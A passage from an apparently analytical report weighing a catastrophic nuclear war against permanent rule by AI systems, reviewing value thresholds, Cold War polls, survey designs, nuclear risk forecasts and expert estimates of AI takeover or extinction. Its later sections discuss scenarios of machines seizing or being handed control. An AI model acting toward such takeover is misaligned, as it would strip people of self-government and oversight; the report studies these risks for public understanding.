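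Counting future people changes the answer because survivors can recover. Huemer (2020) illustrates how long the future might be with 8 billion people living for 80 years each over a million years, which comes to 100 trillion lives. That is 12,500 lifetimes, one after another. Let *G* be the number of lifetimes the future lasts, including the present one. Suppose that for the first five of them, or 400 years, the world after the war has 3 billion people at 0.4, and that it then returns to 8 billion people at 1. The war is then worth (5 × 1.2) + 8(*G* − 5), which is 8*G* − 34, and machine rule is worth 8*wG*. Machine rule is better when

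*w* > 1 − 4.25/*G*.

The longer the future, the closer this gets to 1.

For someone who thinks no amount of comfort can replace self-rule, *w* has to measure everything except self-rule, and it matters only when two futures have equal self-rule. Some survivors of the war have self-rule and nobody under machine rule does, so on this view the war is better at every value of *w*.

| What counts | The war is better when *w* is below |
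|---|---|
| People alive now | 0.15 |
| Everyone, over 800 years | 0.575 |
| Everyone, over 8,000 years | 0.9575 |
| Everyone, over a million years | 0.9997 |
| Self-rule first, comfort only to break ties | No limit: the war is always better |

Only the ranking that counts future people depends on how long the future lasts, and the effect is large. Two people who agree about everything else, but expect 800 and a million more years of history, could choose differently at any *w* between 0.575 and 0.9997. For very long futures the calculation is unusable, because nobody could tell in advance whether life under machines would be 99.9% or 99.99% as good as a free life. The length of the future matters only because the world is assumed to recover after the war. If it stayed at 3 billion people with a quality of life of 0.4 forever, the threshold would be 0.15 however long the future lasted. If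 machines made life better than any free society has managed, *w* would be above 1 and no future, however long, would favour the war.

Putting self-rule first makes the answer stable but hard to accept. The war would still be better even if it left 3,000 people alive instead of 3 billion and the machines offered everyone bliss. Few people treat freedom this way in ordinary life. Someone who accepts a curfew in an epidemic, for example, trades some self-rule for health. The ranking also depends on some survivors of the war governing themselves. If warlords ruled them all, the two outcomes would tie on self-rule and comfort would decide, so the threshold of 0.15 for people alive now would apply again.

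### When neither is better

Perhaps no single ranking is correct. T. M. Scanlon doubts that any theory could explain how the different parts of a good life compare, because so much depends on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that people do compare them, for instance when they consider a well-paid job far from their friends. But a person choosing a job has some idea of both lives and can often move back. Nobody has a similar sense of how to weigh five billion deaths against a permanent loss of self-government.

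If neither outcome is better, they might be exactly equal, or they might be incomparable. Joseph Raz offered a way to tell the difference in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose that someone can't rank the war and machine rule, and then learns that the machines would also cure migraine. If the two had been exactly equal, this small improvement would make machine rule better. Most people who were torn before would still be torn, which suggests that the outcomes were not equal. (It could also mean that one is better and they don't know which. In that case more thought might help, whereas no amount of thought will rank two things that have no ranking.)

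The two outcomes can sometimes be ranked even if they are often incomparable. Suppose a person thinks several ways of weighing the present against the future are reasonable, and calls one outcome better only when they all agree. On the table's figures, and without the ranking that puts self-rule first, that person would choose the war if *w* were below 0.15 and machine rule if *w* were above 0.9997. Between those values, neither would be better. If the ranking that puts self-rule first were included, no value of *w* would make machine rule better, but a hostile enough ruler would still be clearly worse than the war.

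Within that range, a person can rationally choose either outcome. That is enough for someone choosing only for themselves, but a leader choosing for everyone seems to need a better justification for killing five billion people than that the alternative was no better. Many people would conclude that a leader who can't rank the two outcomes should not start the war. They might feel differently if the decision were put to a vote, because people who had agreed to the risk would have less reason to complain, though children could not vote.

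Choices made one after another are more dangerous. Imagine a government that finds the war and machine rule incomparable, turns down machine rule at a *w* of 0.6, and fights. After two billion deaths, the machines offer terms that would put *w* at 0.5. The government still can't rank surrender against fighting on, and it accepts. Each decision was permissible when made, but together they left two billion people dead and the survivors under worse machine rule, which is worse by any of these rankings than accepting the first offer. A chooser who finds the two incomparable may pick either, but before choosing the war, they need to ask whether they would surrender partway through.

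## What people choose when they are asked

During the Cold War, pollsters asked people in Britain and the United States to choose between nuclear war and Communist rule. Their polls are the closest evidence there is for the prediction that humans would choose nuclear war over machine rule. Americans overwhelmingly chose war. More Britons chose Communism than war, but nearly half of the Britons polled wouldn't answer.

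### Red or dead

Time printed the British figures during the Berlin crisis, probably in 1961. According to the magazine, Britain's Gallup poll asked, "Would you rather be Red than dead?" Some 31% chose Red, 21% preferred nuclear war to Communist subjugation, and 48% refused to answer. The question was "loaded", as Time said, because it borrowed a slogan and treated war as certain death. But most people who answered probably saw war in much the same way, since only 3% of Britons thought they had a good chance of surviving an all-out nuclear war.

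In a 1961 American poll from the same crisis, 82% preferred nuclear war to communism, according to *Better Dead Than Red*, an online exhibit by Cold War Civil Defense. The exhibit identifies its source only as "a poll", so the question may have been worded quite differently from the British one.

The British refusals can't explain the whole gap. If everyone who refused had preferred war, the British total for war would have been 69%, still 13 points below the American one. If they had all preferred Communism, its total would have been 79%. The British poll is therefore compatible with a large majority for either.

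Some people may have refused because they thought it was a bad question. In *The Cold War and the West*, a 1962 symposium in *Partisan Review*, one contributor had "no patience or sympathy" with either slogan. The contributor accepted that people might one day have to choose between nuclear war and surrender, but saw no point in choosing while other policies could still prevent that dilemma. Many Britons seem to have felt the same, since 81% put their faith in a summit meeting. Others may have found the two outcomes impossible to compare, or too horrible to think about. The pollsters' total does not separate refusals by reason.

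Americans may have been more willing to choose war partly because they had slightly more hope of surviving it. In *Facing Fear in America*, Lyons reports a Gallup poll taken several months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Asked about their chances of surviving an all-out nuclear war, 5% of Americans said "very good", 37% said "just 50-50" and 52% said "poor". Hardly anyone in either country was confident, but about four in ten Americans gave themselves at least an even chance. They also lived in a much larger country, where it was easier to imagine that some regions would escape. Britons, unlike people on the American mainland, also remembered being bombed.

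Americans also seem to have been very afraid of communism. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) reports a National Opinion Research Center (NORC) survey from January 1963, three months after the crisis had brought the world close to nuclear war. NORC showed 1,482 Americans a list of eight issues and asked which was the most important. Communism in the United States came first with 31%, ahead of the danger of a world war with 24%.

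Another reason Britons were reluctant was that the expected war would start over Berlin. Time quotes them asking why in hell they should fight for the Germans, and only one in eight thought the city was worth a nuclear war.

American and British opinion was much closer when the question was about a risk of war. In late 1958 or early 1959, Gallup asked Americans whether Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was right to keep troops in Berlin even at the risk of war. Time reported that 60% were for staying and 8% for leaving, with the rest undecided or unfamiliar with the problem. In Britain, The Spectator (1959) reported that almost half the population would stay to defend Berlin even at the risk of war. The gap between the two countries was a little over ten points, compared with 61 points when people had to choose between nuclear war and communism. The questions and dates differ, so the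 comparison is rough, but it fits the distinction between accepting a risk of war and accepting war itself.

National pride probably raised the American figures. In a 1982 Gallup International poll for the French magazine *Le Point*, 83% of 2,748 Americans said they would rather fight than submit to Soviet domination, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *When Americans would send in the troops* (1982). Few people want to say they would submit, and "fight" need not mean nuclear war. Support fell to 56% when the same poll asked whether a Soviet invasion of Western Europe would justify American military intervention. Some of that drop must reflect a preference for defending one's own country. Some may also be because a government might actually send troops, whereas saying one would never submit requires no action.

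It is hard to know how much of this pride would carry over to machине rule. People who chose war over Soviet rule were partly refusing conquest by a foreign power. Machine rule might also come by conquest, or it might come through a person's own government, with the flag and anthem unchanged. In that second case, people who would have fought the Soviet Union might not recognise machine rule as something to fight.

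### When war seemed likely

Americans' views on what their government should do about Cuba are a useful check on what they said about communism in general. In September 1962, a month before the missile crisis, Gallup asked 1,701 people whether sending American troops to overthrow Fidel Castro would probably lead to all-out war with Russia. About half (51%) thought it would, and 37% thought it wouldn't. Smith's tables show how each group felt about an invasion.

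| What people expected from an invasion | For invading | Against | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-out war likely | 19% | 69% | 12% |
| All-out war unlikely | 36% | 57% | 7% |

About one in ten Americans (19% of 51%) wanted an invasion that they themselves expected to start an all-out war, which is far below 82%. But these Communists ruled Cuba, not the United States, so Americans had much less to lose by leaving them alone. People's politics may also have shaped their beliefs about the danger, since someone eager to invade has a motive to think it safe. Even so, most people who expected an all-out war didn't want to start one to remove a Communist government ninety miles away.

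Americans were much more willing to run a risk. On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba and warned that the crisis could lead to a nuclear war so destructive that winning it would be worthless. Within hours, Gallup interviewed 553 adults who had listened to him, and found that 84% approved of the blockade and 4% disapproved. People often rally behind a president in a crisis, so the approval figure probably overstates how many had weighed the danger for themselves.

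Most people also carried on much as usual. NORC interviewed 547 people in two Illinois towns between 27 October and 4 November, at the end of the crisis and just after. About 65% had thought about the bomb or fallout in the past week, but only 4% had done anything connected with their safety or survival. A question about an imaginary war is unlikely to make people feel what is at stake if a nuclear crisis on the news changed so few people's behaviour.

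Few Americans seem to want their country to start a nuclear war. In a recent YouGov poll, 56% said the United States should use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, 21% said it should never use them, and 7% said it should use them first in certain circumstances. A government that wanted to stop a machine takeover by force might need to use them first, which only that 7% clearly accept. But YouGov did not ask about a takeover. People who rule out using nuclear weapons first may be picturing an ordinary war, and some might change their minds if they thought humanity was about to lose control permanently.

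### Wanting to live through it

"Better dead than red" could mean that death is better than communist rule, or only that fighting a war is better. Someone who expected America to win and rebuild might choose war without preferring death to communist rule. A survey by researchers at Michigan State University suggests that many Americans expected to rebuild.

*The Fallout Protection Booklet* (Berlo, Bettinghaus and colleagues, 1963) describes telephone interviews with 3,514 people in eight American cities in December 1961. The researchers took names from telephone directories and warned that they could not project the results to the whole population with statistical rigour. They said the answers were similar from city to city, and similar to national surveys where the questions overlapped. Among other things, they read people a series of opinions about nuclear attack and fallout shelters.

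| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a person's duty to try to live as long as he or she can | 89% | 8% | 3% |
| Law and order would return a little while after an attack | 79% | 14% | 7% |
| I wouldn't want to live through an attack if most of my friends and neighbours were dead | 30% | 64% | 6% |
| Life afterwards would be such a savage struggle that it wouldn't be worth living through | 27% | 66% | 7% |
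| An attack would destroy morale so much that the country could not rebuild | 11% | 85% | 4% |

About two-thirds of these people thought life after a nuclear attack would be worth living, even with most of their friends dead. Some 70% expected bombs on their own community, and 77% thought fallout would kill them or make them sick even if the bombs fell elsewhere, but they believed the country would recover. If the Americans who told a pollster in 1961 that they preferred nuclear war to communism thought the same way, they were making something like the recovery argument, not saying that they would rather see humanity end than live under Communists.

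More than a quarter of respondents said life after an attack would not be worth living, and they were judging a world still run by humans. Someone who held that view and also hated the idea of machine rule might think both futures worse than death, but a question that offered only those two options would not reveal this.

Some people who said they preferred death meant that they preferred a quick death to a slow one. In September 1961 the *New York Times* interviewed Americans about a new Soviet "super-bomb", and Realtime 1960s' *Most Americans See No Protection Against Nuclear 'Super-Bomb'* reproduces several answers. Leo Bienvenu, an engineer in Connecticut, said he would rather see his wife and two children "killed outright" than have them starve in a contaminated world. Jim Hulme, a bank teller who lived in an apartment, said he could only run to the basement or get under the bomb and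 "get it over with quick". Both men assumed that they or their families would die anyway, so they could still have badly wanted to live.

### Asking about machines

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, came close to asking about machine rule directly. Its co-founder Max Tegmark described twelve possible futures in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, and the institute asked readers which they preferred. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports the answers of the first 14,866 people.

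Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises the twelve. Machines hold decisive control in several of them:

- Under the **benevolent dictator**, everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing.
- The **protector god** makes people happy while preserving their feeling that they control their own destiny, and hides so well that many doubt it exists.
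- The **zookeeper** keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.
- The **conquerors** decide that humans are a threat or a waste of resources and get rid of them.

In the "self-destruction" future, humanity drives itself extinct, perhaps through nuclear or biological war, before anyone builds a superintelligence. Other futures include a human surveillance state that bans some AI research, and a return to an Amish-like way of life.

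The institute published the results as charts, with no percentages in the text. Even exact percentages would be weak evidence of how people rank the benevolent dictator against self-destruction, because respondents picked only a favourite from a list that included two utopias. Someone who chose the egalitarian utopia could rank those two futures in either order. Self-destruction also means extinction, whereas most people would probably survive many of the nuclear wars considered here. The descriptions mention how the inhabitants feel about their situation, which partly settles the question in advance. The respondents had chosen to take part, many of them presumably because they were interested in AI, so their answers can't be generalised to the public.

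The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a more representative poll with a simpler question. Pollsters surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, after giving them brief descriptions of the terms. About 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible. Among reasons not to develop advanced AI, people gave the highest ratings to those concerning human extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power.

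The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, so the wording deserves a close look. Few people would say yes to an unsafe and uncontrollable machine. The answers do suggest that many Americans care about keeping control as well as staying alive, because enfeeblement was among their main worries. But they could ask for a pause without giving anything up. Nobody told them that it might mean another decade of nuclear danger or delay a cure for a disease they had. The poll therefore doesn't measure how much people would give up to keep control, which is the central question in the comparison with nuclear war.

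Many people have been open to machines in government, despite the fear of superhuman AI. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about replacing some national legislators with an AI that had access to voters' data. Support was about 51% in Europe overall, 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 60% of Americans and 69% of Britons were against the idea.

That poll is older than ChatGPT, and opinions may have changed a great deal since. Some of the support probably reflected dislike of politicians, who are unpopular in many countries. An AI with seats in a parliament would also fall far short of ruling, because the human members could vote to remove it. Still, the answers suggest that government by machine does not repel people everywhere. If machine rule came about through a series of popular reforms, the people who supported them might never think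 of themselves as choosing it.

### Conditions that people call worse than death

In 2016 Emily Rubin, Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern published a survey of 180 hospital patients aged 60 or over with serious illnesses. The patients rated conditions on a scale from worse than death to much better than death. More than half rated each of three conditions as equal to or worse than death: losing control of their bladder and bowels, depending on a breathing machine, and being unable to get out of bed.

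These conditions all involve dependence or a loss of control over one's own body, and pain is not the main problem in any of them. That makes it easier to believe that people could sincerely consider being ruled worse than death. But the patients were mostly imagining conditions they did not have, and people often cope better with a dreaded condition than they expected.

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and often communicate by moving their eyes. In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published a survey of members of a French association for people with the syndrome. Of the 65 who rated their own wellbeing, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. Those who had lived with the condition longer tended to be happier, and 7% of respondents wanted euthanasia.

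The survey's obvious weakness is that the unhappiest of the 168 people invited may have been less likely to respond. More than half of the respondents also said they would not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, though a person can feel that way and still be glad to be alive.

Adaptation is often incomplete. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 29 people paralysed in accidents with 22 lottery winners and a comparison group of 22 other people. On a scale from 0 to 5, the accident victims rated their present happiness at 2.96 on average, which was above the midpoint but below the comparison group's 3.82 and the winners' 4.00. Richard Lucas later used surveys that followed the same people for years and found that severe disability tends to cause a lasting drop in life satisfaction.

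If people adapted to machine rule in a similar way, a poll taken beforehand would exaggerate how bad they would find it. People who told a pollster they would choose nuclear war might, after twenty years of machine rule, be glad they had not been given the choice. The comparison with illness is far from exact, because a paralysed person usually depends on relatives and nurses who try to carry out their wishes, and a machine ruler might not. Machines could also make people content by shaping what they want, and then people saying they were content would be poor evidence that their lives were going well.

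Adaptation would also help the survivors of a nuclear war. Many would get used to hunger, cold and hard work, as people have in other disasters, so polls taken beforehand may exaggerate how bad their lives would be. But the people killed in the war could not adapt, so allowing for adaptation tends to favour a kind machine ruler over a war that kills billions. It favours a cruel ruler much less, since there is no reason to expect people to get used to torture.

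### A survey that would ask the question

No published survey seems to have asked people to choose between a nuclear catastrophe and machine rule. A pollster could easily do this by describing two futures in a few sentences each and asking which is better. In the first, AI systems control the government and the armed forces, nobody can ever remove them, and people live in peace with enough food and good medical care. In the second, people govern themselves, but a nuclear war kills half of humanity.

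The answer would depend heavily on the details, so researchers should vary them at random.

| What varies | Versions | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler | AI systems, a foreign government, a dictator at home | Whether people object to machines or to being ruled |
| How the ruler treats people | Kindly, indifferently, cruelly | How much suffering matters compared with self-rule |
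| Whether people could remove the ruler | At great cost, never | How much people fear lock-in |
| The war | Certain, a 10% risk | Whether people accept the danger but not the disaster |
| The respondent's own fate in the war | Lives, dies, unknown | Whether people would choose war only for others |
| Who is choosing | The respondent, a national leader | Whether people would want a government to act on their preference |

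Those details combine into 216 different questions. To have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference between any two of them, researchers would need about 400 people for each, or more than 86,000 in all. In a conjoint design, each respondent instead gets a random combination of details, and researchers compare everyone who read about a kind ruler with everyone who read about a cruel one, whatever else their questions contained. About 1,200 people would be enough to test any single row of the table. Testing how the details interact, such as whether lock-in matters more when the ruler is cruel, would take a larger sample.

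A second set of questions could find the point at which people change their minds. The pollster might ask whether someone would keep humans in charge at a 1% risk of nuclear war, then at 5%, 20% and so on. By the earlier formula, that point is (1 − *m*) / (1 − *n*), where *m* is the value the person puts on machine rule and *n* the value they put on a future with a nuclear catastrophe. If the pollster knows *n*, they can work out *m*. For example, someone who sets *n* at 0.3 and would accept a risk of up to 20% values machine rule at 0.86, so they see it as a real but fairly small loss.

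The same questions would help catch answers that people give for show. Someone who prefers a certain nuclear war to certain machine rule must think *m* is lower than *n*, and by this formula should accept any risk of war to keep humans in charge. If that person refuses a 50% risk, the first answer was probably defiance. The test isn't perfect, because some people reject the averaging behind the formula or get confused by percentages.

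Follow-up questions would help too. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that polls on the bombing of Hiroshima need them. Pollsters need to ask Americans who oppose any use of the atomic bomb whether they would still oppose it if that meant ending the war without a Japanese surrender, and ask those who favour a demonstration strike what they would do if it failed. In polls on war or machine rule, pollsters should ask people who choose war whether they would keep fighting after the first billion deaths if the machines offered good terms. They should ask people who choose machine rule whether they would still choose it if the machines might turn cruel later.

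Finally, the survey should let people decline to choose and then ask them why. People who declined were the largest group in the British poll, and nobody knows how many were undecided, how many were frightened and how many thought a sensible government would never let the choice arise.

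## How likely and how deadly each catastrophe is

A pollster can set the risk of nuclear war at 1% or 20% to see where people change their minds, but someone actually making the choice would need to know how likely a nuclear war is, how many people it would kill, and how likely machines are to take over. Nobody knows any of this well, though some estimates are much better than others.

### Risks that grow and risks that people run once

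Nuclear war is a state risk, which means it becomes more likely the longer countries keep nuclear weapons. Building a superintelligence is closer to a step risk, which people face once. Nick Bostrom used both terms in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he compared a step risk to crossing a minefield. Running across twice as fast doesn't halve the danger, but getting rid of nuclear weapons twice as soon would roughly halve the danger from them.

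If the chance of nuclear war is *r* each year, the chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − *r*, and the chance of at least one war in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*.

If the risk of nuclear war is 0.5% a year, the risk over thirty years is about 14%. (Jackson Wagner's 15% came from adding up the yearly risks.) At 1% a year, it is about 26%. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* compares the way this risk accumulates to a frequent flyer's chance of a long delay. If the chance is 1 in 100 on each flight, the chance of at least one long delay in 100 flights is about 63%. At 0.5% a year, a nuclear war is more likely than not within 139 years.

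The formula treats *r* as known, which matters more over long periods. If *r* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, it averages 1%, and the chance of war over two hundred years is about 58%. Using the average in the formula gives 87%, because that leaves out the even chance that *r* is only 0.1%.

AI risk isn't purely a step risk either. Companies release more capable systems every few months, and each release could go wrong. If people lose control gradually, by handing over one decision after another, there may be no single step.

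### The yearly chance of nuclear war

Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and neither has used them in a war in the 77 years since. That record is only weak evidence about the annual risk, *r*. The chance of going 77 years without such use would be about 93% if the risk were 0.1% a year, 46% if it were 1%, and 10% if it were 3%.

Researchers therefore ask people who have thought about the problem. For the largest such study, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. They asked how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, while a sample of the American public said 10%. Spread evenly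 over the years, these come to about 0.25%, 0.05% and 0.5% a year. Wagner's rate was about the same as the public's and about twice the experts'.

The median participant spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. Nobody can check a forecast for 2045 yet, so the researchers also asked each participant to guess the median expert's answer, as an early indication of skill. But they acknowledged that most evidence of forecasting skill concerns events one to six months away, and most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe.

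Other forecasts asked about different events, so the figures below aren't directly comparable. The thirty-year column applies the formula to each yearly rate.

| Event | Who estimated it | Yearly risk | Risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 million dead | Experts, 2024 | 0.25% | 7% |
| More than 10 million dead | Superforecasters, 2024 | 0.05% | 1.5% |
| More than 10 million dead | Sample of the US public, 2024 | 0.5% | 14% |
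| At least a tenth of humanity dead | 12 experts, 2022 | 0.11% | 3% |
| At least a tenth of humanity dead | 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 0.05% | 1.5% |
| Full-scale nuclear war | Metaculus forecasters, 2022 | 0.35% | 10% |

The estimates for a tenth of humanity come from a 2022 forecasting tournament. They are the closest match to this report's definition of a nuclear catastrophe, which is one that kills hundreds of millions of people or more. Superforecasters gave almost the same yearly risk for a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity as for one that killed 10 million people. That would make sense only if nearly every nuclear war that killed 10 million people went on to kill 800 million, so these methods probably can't distinguish a risk of 0.05% from one of 0.1%.

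Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* puts the risk for 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, at 0.35%, similar to that of an average Cold War year. If a year that tense carried a risk of 0.35%, a long-run average of 0.5% looks high. Experts may also have overestimated the danger before. In a 2005 survey for the American senator Richard Lugar, 79 security specialists gave a median estimate of 20% for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack came, though that would happen four times out of five even if the estimate were right.

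Nuclear risk also varies a great deal from year to year, so someone deciding whether to accept another decade of it should consider which decade it is. The median participant in Williams and colleagues' survey thought that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the danger. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the danger.

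People sound more alarmed about nuclear war when they answer in words than when they give numbers. According to polls that Williams and colleagues cite, the share of American adults who considered nuclear war very or fairly likely within ten years rose from 34% in February 2022 to 67% two years later. Some respondents may have been picturing a single bomb, and people mean very different things by such phrases. In a 2018 survey, readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. So when someone tells a pollster that they would accept "a risk" of war to keep humans in charge, the size of the risk they have in mind is hard to know.

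### How many people a war would kill

Blast, heat and fire would kill the first victims. In 2019 researchers at Princeton University simulated a war between NATO and Russia that spread from the battlefield to cities. They estimated that it would kill 34 million people and injure another 57 million within a few hours. The estimate excludes fallout and later effects.

Most of the deaths in the highest estimates come from famine. Burning cities would send up soot, and if it reached the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash it out, it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests across the world. In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues modelled six amounts of soot and calculated how many people each country could still feed. In their smallest scenario, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons, which kill 27 million people directly and leave about 255 million without food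 two years later. In their largest, the United States, its allies and Russia use 4,400 weapons, which kill some 360 million people directly, and more than 5 billion could starve.

Xia and colleagues assumed that international trade in food would stop, so their results were very bad for countries that import most of their food. Researchers at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a charity, argue that people could prevent much of the famine by moving crops to warmer places, farming seaweed and keeping trade going. Perhaps they could, but governments would have to organise this within months of the worst disaster in history.

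Other critics doubt that so much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a war with 100 weapons and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, so the world hardly cooled. Alan Robock and other researchers who expect a nuclear winter replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled an area with too little to burn.

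The US Congress asked for an independent review, and the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) did not settle the dispute. The committee ran no models of its own, gave no death toll and left out fallout, which was outside its remit. It accepted that smoke in the stratosphere could last for years and disrupt harvests, but found large uncertainties at every step, especially in how modern cities burn and how people would respond. Its baseline for a large war was 2,000 warheads, less than half as many as in Xia and colleagues' largest scenario. The committee also noted that some earlier studies had assumed countries would fire every weapon they had, when about half was more likely. Scientists were still arguing months later, as Ross (2025) described in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*

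Five billion deaths is therefore better read as a severe case than as a best guess. But counting only direct deaths probably gives too low a figure, because people would also die from fallout, disease and the loss of hospitals, fuel and fertiliser. The dispute also matters for the forecasts, because the 360 million direct deaths in Xia and colleagues' largest war are only about 4% of the world's population today. To kill a tenth of humanity, a nuclear war would probably have to cause a famine or something equally deadly.

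### Survival and recovery

If a war killed 5 billion of the 8.3 billion people now alive, the 3.3 billion survivors would be about as many people as were alive in the mid-1960s. If it killed 7 billion, the 1.3 billion survivors would still be more than the world's population in 1800. At a growth rate of 1% a year, which the world exceeded for much of the twentieth century, the population would take about 93 years to return to 8.3 billion from 3.3 billion, and about twice as long from 1.3 billion.

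Forecasters think extinction by nuclear war is very unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* describes the 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants and asked about nuclear catastrophe and nuclear extinction separately. According to the tournament's full report, the median expert put nuclear extinction by 2100 at 0.55% and the median superforecaster at 0.074%. Their estimates for a war that killed at least a tenth of humanity were 8% and 4%. Dividing one by the other suggests that experts expected about one such war in fifteen to end in extinction, and superforecasters about one in fifty-four. (Dividing medians like this is only a rough guide to what individuals believed.)

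Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from irreversible collapse, in which people survive but can never restore a civilisation with a viable future. They add that recovery need not mean bringing back today's institutions or technologies. The tournament asked about deaths and extinction but not about irreversible collapse, the outcome that matters most to the recovery argument.

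In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century, including extinction and permanent collapse. Combined with the tournament experts' 8% chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity, this implies that humanity would fail to recover from about one such war in eighty. A recovery probability of about 99% would make the recovery argument very strong. But Ord's figure is a personal judgement, and the experts thought extinction from nuclear war was about five times as likely as all the outcomes Ord counted. Nobody has much evidence on these questions, and the most destructive wars might be much harder to recover from than the average one.

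### The chance of AI takeover or extinction

For several years, the most quoted figure for AI risk came from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Of these researchers, 1,321 estimated how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was much higher because some people gave very high answers.

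Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the framing of the survey's question promoted the idea of an existential threat. The survey's leader replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate the survey's robustness.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report. These figures come from 1,489 answers, and only about a tenth of the people contacted responded to the survey. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the true median is lower. The answers are also nearly two years old, a long time in this field.

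The answer depends a lot on who is asked. Before a Harvard event on AI risk began, the audience's average answer to a similar question was 50.5%.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a more recent survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked only about deaths. In May and June 2026, AI experts estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Their median answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030.

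| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. By these estimates, AI is the greater danger only if it improves quickly.

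People inside the AI companies have given higher figures. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) also lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50%, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI. These figures have different deadlines and conditions, so they aren't directly comparable. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times) also quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate the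 risk.

Sceptics question whether the numbers are scientific. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that a scientific claim must be one that somebody could disprove. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, says that making a virus involves so many delicate steps that a machine's attempt would probably fail. His objection counts against one route to extinction, but it is much weaker evidence that machines couldn't take control, because a virus that wiped people out would not help a machine rule them.

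A more basic problem for comparing machine rule with war is that almost none of these estimates isolates the probability of machine rule. The AI Impacts question merges extinction with disempowerment. The Forecasting Research Institute counts deaths, so a machine that took permanent control without killing anyone would not register. Hubinger was talking about extinction. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, did single out loss of control. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of it being catastrophic and irreversible "in the very near term", but that is not a numerical estimate.

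If a free and peaceful future is worth 1, kind machine rule 0.8 and extinction 0, someone who answers 10% to AI Impacts' merged question expects to lose 0.1 if they mean extinction but only 0.02 if they mean kind machine rule. Two researchers could therefore give the same answer even though their expected losses differ fivefold.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction and would, on average, kill about half of the people now alive. By that guess, a 10% risk of takeover means a 2.5% risk of extinction and a 7.5% risk that people survive under machine rule. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12% and the chance of AI extinction at 3%, so about one such catastrophe in four would kill everyone. For nuclear war,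 the proportion was one in fifteen.

### When waiting is worth the risk

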